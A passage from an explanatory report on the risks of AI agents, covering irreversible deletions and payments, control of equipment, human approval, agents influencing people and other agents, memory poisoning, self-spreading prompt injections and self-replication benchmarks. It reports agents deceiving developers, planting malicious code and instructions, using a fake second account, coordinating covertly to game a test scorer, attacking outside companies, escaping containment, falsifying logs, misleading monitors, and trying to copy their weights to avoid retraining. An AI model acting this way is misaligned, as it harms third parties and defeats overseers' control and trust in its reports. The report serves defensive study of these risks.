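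An operator usually does better to start with the permission than with the model, because it can narrow a token the same day but cannot retrain the model. The safety rules PocketOS had written for its agent did not prevent the deletion.

### Moving money

An agent can move money through a payment tool, a company card, a trading account or a browser logged in to a bank. The number of public payment tools has grown quickly. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

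The method of payment largely determines whether anyone can get the money back. The payer can dispute a card payment through the card issuer, which may take weeks. Once a bank transfer has arrived, recovering it generally depends on the banks and on the money still being in the recipient's account. Cryptocurrency has no central institution that can reverse a confirmed transfer, so the sender needs the recipient's cooperation. An operator can make an agent's mistakes easier to recover from by choosing a slower payment method.

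An agent can also pay twice by mistake. If a payment request gets no response, the agent cannot tell whether the payment failed or the confirmation was lost, so it may try again. Payment systems can prevent this by giving each request a reference number and refusing duplicates.

A limit on each payment does not limit the total loss. If the expense agent may pay up to £200 per claim but has no daily limit, 500 false claims could cost £100,000. The blast radius is the total that the account can send before somebody notices. Using a separate account that holds only one day's expected claims caps this total, and no instruction to the agent can raise the cap.

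It is unclear how much money agents move on their own. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy identified a group of similar tool calls for trading cryptocurrency for profit, which scored an average of 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades took place, because real and simulated trades look the same from the model's side. Financial regulators could see more by monitoring the tools, as Stein did in a trial project with the UK's financial authorities.

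### Operating physical equipment

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as pumping water at a waterworks. An agent can read the sensors and recommend a setting, leaving a technician to decide whether to turn the valve, or it can send commands directly to the equipment.

When an agent only gives advice, a technician can check it against a gauge, the sound of the pump and years of experience. This protection depends on the technician's judgement, and a persuasive recommendation can still cause harm if the technician follows it. An agent that controls the equipment directly bypasses this check and leaves little time for correction, because a valve may open before a person can read an alert.

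In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a process needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. They strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions, and warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. These recommendations are based on expert judgement rather than trials with agents.

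In Anthropic's Project Fetch (2025), two teams of employees with no robotics background tried to make a robot dog fetch a ball. The team that could consult Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. People remained in charge of the robot throughout, so the trial measured how much Claude's advice helped them, and it had very few participants.

Direct control has a longer history in chemistry. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues connected a system based on GPT-4 to laboratory equipment (*Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, 2023). The system planned two well-known types of reaction and wrote code that made a machine measure and mix the liquids. The reactions yielded the intended products. When the code for one device failed, the system consulted the documentation and corrected it. People still moved the sample plates by hand, but they made none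 of the decisions.

These trials show that language models can help to operate equipment and, in a controlled setting, direct some of it, but not how often an agent would make a dangerous mistake in a working plant. Anthropic found a group of tool calls about moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, with an average risk score of 4.8 out of 10, though the calls may have come from simulations. The best-documented accidents with language-model agents involve data rather than machinery. It is reasonable to fear that an agent could wreck a pump or injure a worker, but no pattern of such accidents has been established yet.

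The fear still justifies precautions, because restoring a backup cannot undo an injury to a person. Industrial engineers already use interlocks, devices that prevent a dangerous state whatever command the control software sends. A pressure valve that opens mechanically will work just as well if the mistaken command came from an agent.

### How often do agents take irreversible actions?

The best available measurement of what agents can change directly is Anthropic's February 2026 study of ordinary use. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker, but accident counts are not enough to answer this question because they leave out the actions that went well.

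Anthropic had Claude examine a random sample of nearly a million tool calls, each in context, including the preceding conversation. Claude estimated that 80 per cent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for approval.

The 0.8 per cent of calls that Claude judged irreversible are about 8,000 actions. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, so most of them may have been minor. The 73 per cent of calls that appeared to involve a person is an upper bound, because Anthropic's check found that Claude sometimes wrongly identified human involvement but was nearly always right when it found none. At least 27 per cent of calls, about 270,000, therefore seem to have had no human involvement.

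Anthropic gives the two figures separately, so the share of actions that were both irreversible and unsupervised is unknown. If people supervised irreversible actions as often as any others, about 2,200 calls in the sample would have been both. The number could be much lower if operators focus their supervision on risky steps, or higher if agents mostly send emails unsupervised.

The sample also over-represents long tasks. An agent that edits a file 200 times contributes 200 calls, while one that makes a single large payment contributes one. This probably makes the average action look safer than the average task. The data cover only one developer's models, and Anthropic could not reliably separate real use from tests.

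An agent cannot easily tell from a conversation whether an action is reversible. Before April 2026, the same deletion at Railway could be undone for 48 hours if made through the website, but took effect immediately if made through the API. The agent's conversation may not have revealed this difference, and PocketOS did not know about it.

Data from Claude Code give some idea of how long agents work without interruption. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Even short turns leave room for a serious accident, since an agent can delete a database in nine seconds. The study describes use in late 2025 and early 2026, and the figures may have changed considerably since.

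### Does human approval stop mistakes?

Requiring human approval can catch an agent's mistakes. Grigorev caught the duplicates because he saw a long list of new items and knew that it made no sense. People also correct agents during ordinary work. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions to Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Supervisors therefore notice some problems, but these data don't measure what share they notice.

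A test with planted errors can measure that share. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, most developers did not refuse the planted dangerous command. People seem to learn to say yes when they are asked repeatedly, and experienced users of Claude Code more often work without manual approval altogether.

Grigorev made his second decision after thinking about it, not out of habit. He read the agent's announcement and agreed because he didn't know that the state file had changed. A more attentive person with the same information might well have done the same. An approval request should therefore identify what will actually change. Unlike "clean up the duplicates", "remove the live database and its backups" would have given him a reason to stop.

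Agents sometimes ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic considers this a useful form of oversight but warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments. The agent at PocketOS never asked about the deletion, although the project's rules prohibited destructive steps unless someone requested them.

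Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action because, it says, this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers to ask whether people can intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but the evidence on habitual approval supports its first point. Its alternative works less well for fast, destructive actions like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds and left no time for a supervisor to intervene.

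It is better to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would request approval eight times rather than 1,000, and a person can give eight requests some thought. Fixed rules in the harness, based on tools and targets, have to determine which calls need approval, because the agent may not recognise the danger. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) includes irreversible side effects such as deleting, sending and publishing among the threats to an agent system. It suggests responses including confirmation and "fail-closed" execution, which stops an action if the check on it fails. By the same logic, silence from an absent approver should count as a refusal.

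Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one by text message, so that a person at least sees the request. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reads each plan and carries it out himself, and an automated process restores a backup every night to check that it works.

Delay protects against the approver's mistakes as well as the agent's. Since the accident, Railway has held every deletion for 48 hours before making it final, including those made through the API. An operator can therefore reverse a carelessly approved deletion if someone notices within two days. When a message has to arrive or a machine has to move immediately, delay is no use, and the operator has to rely on limits set beforehand, such as a list of permitted recipients or an interlock on the machine.

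## What can an agent cause through people and other agents?

Interlocks and narrow credentials limit what an agent can do with its own tools, but not what other people or agents do at its request. An agent has an indirect effect when another person or agent takes the action. The expense agent cannot approve claims, for example, but a misleading summary from it may lead a manager to approve one. The company's log will then show a valid approval by an authorised person.

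A list of the agent's own permissions therefore understates what it can cause. To estimate the rest, a defender can draw an arrow from each agent to every person or agent that acts on its output, then follow the arrows. Suppose the expense agent can write to a shared folder, a purchasing agent takes orders from that folder, and a supplier ships whatever the purchasing agent orders. The expense agent can then cause a delivery even though it has no purchasing tool.

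This gives the worst case, because any person or agent in the chain may refuse. If the purchasing agent accepts one improper order in ten and the supplier ships half of those it receives, an improper order has a 5 per cent chance of being shipped. The chance can be higher in practice, because an agent can reword a refused request and try again, and two agents built on the same model may accept the same bad argument.

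Two incidents in July 2026, both of which began as cybersecurity tests, provide unusually detailed evidence of what agents can cause through people and other agents. In one, an agent tried to get people to do what it could not do itself. In the other, hundreds of agents helped one another attack an outside company.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two ranges that tested seven models over 122 runs. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers,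 which normally block help with hacking.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent). These percentages are a poor guide to either model's general tendencies because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not fully separate, since some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

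In the most serious case, Mythos 5 mistook two real software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches it found while researching the task, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). One of them maintained myNetwork, a network scanner with public code. The agent wrongly concluded that infecting myNetwork would give it control of a system in the simulated network.

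Anyone can propose a change to a public project like myNetwork, but only a maintainer can accept it. The agent therefore needed somebody else's permission, and it tried several ways to get it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that it:

- proposed a change containing malicious code and pressed the maintainer to accept it
- sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer, some with malicious downloads
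- hid instructions in a bug report, aimed at the maintainer's AI coding assistant
- created a second account, which posed as an independent user and vouched for the change.

### Who stopped it

Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed the malicious code while looking for projects to strengthen his CV, and posted a public warning. According to Reuters (2026), the agent replied that the change was harmless, and its second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, agreed. Demir said the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone".

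Demir, a volunteer with no formal role in the project, ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his conclusion, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change for security reasons. AISI's summary credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but Demir had warned about it first.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although a diagram from its technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that the agent briefly had access to an isolated environment where a suspicious user was testing the agent's code. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

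Demir succeeded because the agent could not edit the evidence he had. A second opinion normally makes an approval safer, but here it came from the same agent under another name. A company faces a similar problem if two managers must approve a large claim and both read only the expense agent's summary. At least one of them should see the original hotel bill.

### Causes and cautions

The agents used internet access that AISI had deliberately given them, so the incident was not a sandbox escape. They did not try to break out of their isolated machines or attack AISI's own systems.

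AISI identifies several contributing causes. The challenge was hard, and the agent kept looking for a way to solve it. In some runs, AISI had supplied the wrong prompt, which led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the task's limits. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. AISI also had no system designed to monitor the runs in real time.

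The wrong prompt only partly explains the agent's behaviour, because it behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. The event appears to meet the US agencies' definition of a control incident, since nobody directed the agent to deceive anyone.

AISI urges caution in interpreting the results because it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. SC Media reports that the agent's written reasoning sometimes referred to the real world and sometimes treated everything as part of the test.

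### Hundreds of agents at OpenAI

Earlier the same month, agents at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most detailed outside account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI for a total of six days, along with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

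OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work in isolation. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. As at AISI, the usual cyber filters were off.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where others could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were taking part in the resulting exchange. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on what METR calls an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 had joined the attack.

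Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents later gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

The apparent motive was to cheat on the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers ExploitGym asked for, but they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, not to steal solutions. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they feared, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had.

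### How agents influenced one another

The agents divided the work among themselves. While one prominent coordinator was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents also put their own tasks at risk to help the rest. Coordinators looked for agents near the end of their runs, asked them to try experiments that would probably make them fail, and pressured those that hesitated.

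One agent can get another to go ahead with an action it has held back from. In an exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. This differs from Hardy's confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses authority that it really has, because neither agent had any authority over Hugging Face's systems.

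Agents also sometimes restrained one another. When one suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people), and the first agent dropped it. A few agents refused to join the attack.

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

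Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, the 1,200 that used the board made up 6 per cent. A defender who looked only at a typical agent would therefore have seen little wrong, even though nearly all the agents on the board participated. From these figures, contact with the group appears to have mattered a great deal, but its influence can't be separated from the effect of the impossible tasks that led many agents to the board.

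The group was not well organised either. Agents interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. METR is unsure how much coordination helped or distracted them, but it judges that they reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

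### How far METR's account can be trusted

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of its evidence dates from the final week. It excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it made some editing decisions partly to keep developers willing to invite investigators, but it stands by its findings.

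The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They delegated much of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made errors that METR did not notice for some time, and METR cannot rule out that they deliberately misled it. The agents in the incident had falsified some records of their own actions, so investigators cannot assume that logs from such an event are reliable.

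METR's counts of agents and messages are more trustworthy than its account of the agents' motives. The counts come mainly from simple searches of the stored messages and transcripts, and METR traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. METR used an AI system to infer motives from the agents' written reasoning, and did not have time to check those classifications in detail.

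### Agents are not independent

If agents can share what they learn, an operator with a thousand of them cannot estimate the total risk by assessing one and multiplying by a thousand. Suppose each agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of discovering a serious weakness in some outside system. If the agents are isolated, only about five will discover it. If they can communicate, all thousand can use the weakness once any one of them discovers it, and there is a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one will.

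Similarly, at OpenAI on 11 July, one agent discovered a weakness at Hugging Face, and another confirmed it and told the rest. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose quickly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent.

Agents can also combine their permissions. An agent that reads payroll records and an agent that answers emails from strangers may each lack part of Willison's lethal trifecta. If they share a folder, together they have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An operator should therefore apply such rules to every group of agents that can exchange text, as well as to each agent.

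### Shared services can carry messages

OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through an internal service that the company had provided for another purpose. A diagram of such a system would normally show a line from each agent to the service but none between the agents. If ten agents share one folder, the diagram would show ten lines, but 45 pairs of agents could exchange messages.

This mistake can affect incident response as well as design. On 4 July, heavy agent traffic caused the service at OpenAI to fail. The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased an earlier message board. The tests then resumed. OpenAI says one of its teams had seen message-board activity in late May, but that the leaders handling the July failure did not know how significant it was. They repaired the service without realising that agents were using it to communicate, and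 the agents soon set up another board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

The shared service may also belong to someone else. In AISI's test, one agent used the public code-sharing site GitHub to offer cooperation to others working on the same challenge. A defender should list who can write to each service and who reads from it, then mark a trust boundary between the agents.

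### Outsiders belong in the threat model

The AISI and OpenAI tests unintentionally affected other people and organisations, including Demir, the two developers, GitHub, Hugging Face, and a customer of the cloud provider Modal whose application OpenAI's agents took over. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents.

Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which a partner's misconfiguration gave Claude models internet access during cyber tests. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its name resembled that of the fictional target.

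An operator who listed the affected parties from the task description would have missed all of these. The list should start from what the agent can reach, which for an agent with open internet access includes strangers it mistakes for part of its task.

### Are test incidents a guide to ordinary use?

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks describing these agents as "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incidents possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks the more immediate danger is people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Willison also found AISI's result unsurprising, because the institute had combined internet access with disabled filters.

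OpenAI's data partly support this view. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent) remained unsolved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the harness and standing instructions used for ChatGPT. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no incidents as severe as the four it had already identified.

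Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls AISI's experiment reasonable practice but takes the agents' behaviour "extremely seriously". He points out that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised, and that this happened with models from several developers. He argues that the developers have enormous financial incentives to prevent this and still cannot.

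The best evidence for his position comes from Anthropic. The company originally described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic then re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A permissive test gives an agent the chance to do harm, but it doesn't explain why the agent continues despite signs that the harm may be real.

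Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

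The incidents cannot supply a failure rate for expense agents. They do show what current agents are capable of, and many of the conditions behind them also occur outside tests:

| Condition in the tests | Outside tests |
|---|---|
| The task is to attack a computer system | Unusual, except in security work |
| The developer's cyber filters are off | Unusual for products offered to the public |
| The agent can use the internet | Normal for agents that browse or do research |
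| The agent cannot finish the task within its limits | Routine, for example when a receipt is lost or a login has expired |
| Nobody watches the agent as it works | Likely when it runs in the background |
| Several agents share a service | Likely wherever a company runs more than one |

Hacking tasks and disabled filters probably explain much of the severity, so events in ordinary use are likely to be milder. But even rare, mild failures can add up over thousands of sessions.

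Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against treating the incidents as all alike. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while AISI allowed internet access on purpose and other developers allowed it by accident. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he says. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

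However, monitoring often depends on another model, which the agent may also influence. One set of Anthropic's new monitors missed the incident when run on the Mythos 5 transcript because the agent's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Defenders should therefore include the monitor among the systems an agent can influence.

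## How can an agent's influence outlast its session or reach other machines?

An operator who notices an agent misbehaving can end its session. This stops the agent's tool calls, but its influence can continue in four ways. Each depends on something different, so stopping one may not stop the others.

| Kind of persistence | What persists | What it depends on | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Notes that a later session loads | A store that survives the session, and an agent that trusts it | Deleting the false notes or restoring an earlier version |
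| Things left behind | Scheduled jobs, running programs, live credentials | The host that runs the job, or the service that accepts the credential | Removing the job or revoking the credential |
| Instructions passed on | Text that one agent writes and another obeys | Agents that read from and write to the same places | Removing every copy of the text or closing the channel |
| Copies of the agent | The agent's software and instructions, sometimes with the model itself | A host with enough computing power | Shutting down every copy |

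### Memory that shapes later sessions

In memory poisoning, an attacker inserts false or malicious text into the memory that an agent keeps between sessions. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on OpenClaw, an agent that people direct through messaging apps. They planted an invented policy rule in its memory, which caused the agent to keep refusing harmless requests in later sessions. The case study shows that a single piece of text can have a lasting effect, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

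Memory can also go wrong without an attacker. Su and colleagues point out that an agent may store something its model made up and then reason from it in later tasks. Suppose the expense agent wrongly notes that taxi fares under £50 need no receipt. After it submits 30 claims on that basis, its own records will seem to confirm the rule.

To end the effect, the operator has to delete the false note and anything the agent derived from it. This is much easier if the store records when each note arrived and where it came from, because the operator can then remove everything that came from one suspect email.

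### Things left behind that act later

A scheduled job runs at set times whether or not the agent that created it still exists. An access key keeps giving access to the same systems until it expires or someone revokes it. Neither needs a language model by then, so a better-trained model would make no difference.

These leftovers are often innocent. An employee might ask the expense agent to send a weekly spending report to a consultant, whose contract ends a month later. If nobody cancels the job, the consultant will keep receiving confidential figures. Other agents can also use leftovers, as some did with an earlier agent's accounts in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test.

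An operator can limit the problem by issuing credentials that expire with the session and by keeping a list of everything the agent creates. Without such a list, someone has to search every system the agent could reach.

### Why delayed effects are hard to trace

Suppose the expense agent creates a scheduled job on Monday afternoon and exits. At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, the job sends a file to an unknown computer. An investigator has to connect the two events, and *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual records do not connect them.

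The agent's own log contains the prompts, the model's responses and the tool calls. It records the creation of the job but not what the job does later, because the job runs outside the agent's software. The host's log shows the file leaving, but the program that sent it was started by the host's scheduler, not by the agent. An investigator who traces the job back to the agent still can't tell from the host's log which request led to it. The request matters because creating a scheduled job is normal if the user asked for one.

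Some monitoring tools combine both kinds of record, typically by following the programs an agent starts and matching events that happen close together in time. Neither method works here, because the agent did not start the scheduler and ten hours have passed.

AgentLoupe labels each file the agent writes with the model exchange that led to it. Any program that later opens the file inherits the label. Bao and colleagues tested this on a scheduled job and on a file of planted instructions that a later session read, and traced both back to their origin. The tool slowed the agent's work by at most 8 per cent.

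Two case studies are not enough to establish the method's reliability, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it misses a link or reports a false one. If labels spread too freely, almost everything on the host will appear to come from the agent. The labels also exist within one computer's operating system, so they would not by themselves track an effect into another party's cloud service.

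An investigator who can't trace a job to the agent that created it may blame an outside intruder. If they then delete only the job, the agent stays in service and may create another.

### Instructions that spread between agents

A planted instruction can include a request to pass it on. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for attacking its own models, had found prompt injections that replicate themselves. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that agents copied the text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI compared this to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The agents were in a simulation, and OpenAI saw no effects outside it.

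In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated a prompt that spread between AI applications, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

Whether such text spreads widely depends on how many other agents each affected agent misleads. If each one writes to 20 others and 10 per cent of those obey, it misleads two more on average, and the number grows with every round. If only 4 per cent obey, the average is 0.8, and the spread dies out after reaching about five agents in total for each one initially affected.

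OpenAI plans to train future models not to reproduce such text, which would lower the share that obey. Cross also cites outside commentators who recommend limiting which agents have write tools. In the example, if each agent could write to only five others, even a 10 per cent success rate would mean that an average of 0.5 recipients obeyed per agent. But if the agents shared a weakness and nearly all of them obeyed, even five recipients would be too many.

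Restarting the agents does not remove the text from their inboxes and shared folders. A single copy in an old email could start the spread again, so the operator has to search archives as well as live systems.

### Copies of the agent itself

An agent can also persist by running on another host. If its model runs on the developer's servers, a copy of the harness on a new host still has to send every request to the developer, who can stop the copy by closing the account. A copy that includes the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, doesn't need the developer's servers and can run for as long as its host has power, storage and suitable processors.

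In work from the research organisation Palisade, Air and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability for this kind of replication (whether it can make a working copy if it tries) from its propensity (whether it tries). Most published tests measure capability.

### Tests of the separate skills

The UK AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench in April 2025 to test the skills that replication requires. Its 20 task families cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a model on it and keeping access to it. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families.

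The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks progress on 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models had exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping access. The institute considered these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because its tasks were simplified and an agent outside a test would have to complete them in sequence without being noticed.

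An agent can score well on separate tasks and still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence. If it succeeded 60 per cent of the time at each of four stages, with one attempt at each, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. The real figure could be higher if the agent can retry, or lower if the output of one stage is not quite suitable for the next. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-replication, found "significant obstacles" to persistent replication, including the models' difficulty in retaining context.

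### Tests of the whole chain

In May 2026, Air and colleagues published a test of the entire sequence, in which each agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its harness there, and get the copy to answer requests. The researchers had built the servers for the test and isolated them from other systems.

| Model | Model it copied | Working copies, all runs | Success rate, excluding refusals |
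|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 59 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights anyone can download. They could not copy themselves, because their own weights are secret and they ran on their developers' servers. The 81 per cent figure for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it spread a different, weaker model, and any further spread would depend on what that weaker model could do.

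Air and colleagues note that the small Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, but the comparison is not quite fair because Qwen had fewer gigabytes to move and used a different harness that divided the work between two agents.

The results by stage show why scores for individual stages can mislead. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, was nearly as successful at copying as at breaking in. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the table probably understates what current models can do.

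Refusals lower the success rate across all runs, but a defender cannot rely on them. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of runs against the first server, 0 per cent against the second and 78 per cent against the third. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its safety training.

The researchers then tested whether copies could make further copies. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts at the second step and 6 per cent at the third, excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented computer to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It did so without human intervention after the initial instruction, and the researchers then stopped the chain. This shows that a chain is possible, but a single run is weak evidence of how often one would succeed.

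### From a test to a defended network

Air and colleagues list several ways their test was easier than a real attack. Each server had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection. Each also stored login details where a real application rarely would. The agents knew which server to attack, and every server had processors powerful enough to run the model.

Few computers on the internet have such processors, and fewer still are both reachable and easy to break into. Air and colleagues think finding them would probably be the main obstacle to replication outside a test, but they did not test that step. Their success rates therefore apply only when a suitable, poorly defended target is available. An organisation with ordinary security should expect much lower rates on its own network, though nobody has published an estimate of how much lower.

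### Would an agent try to copy itself?

By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no model spontaneously attempt to replicate. But Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues tested 32 models, and 11 replicated when given a reason to, in prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed".

Other experiments applied pressure less directly. Air and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. In another experiment, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate themselves when they had access to a group of servers and their work came under operational pressure.

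These results come from artificial situations, mostly with models that are now old, so they do not predict how often a working agent would try to spread. They do suggest that whether an agent tries depends heavily on circumstances. Its own inclinations hardly matter if a person instructs it to spread.

### METR's threat model

In 2024 METR, the organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat model. METR defines it as the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. METR treats this as one of two developments that could lead to AI systems seizing power; the other is AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold.

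Replication is a concern because it can leave an operator unable to shut an agent down. The operator can stop an agent that runs on the operator's own servers, but not one that buys computing power elsewhere or takes it from others. If each copy can support more than one further copy before someone shuts it down, the number of copies grows, and defenders have to find every one.

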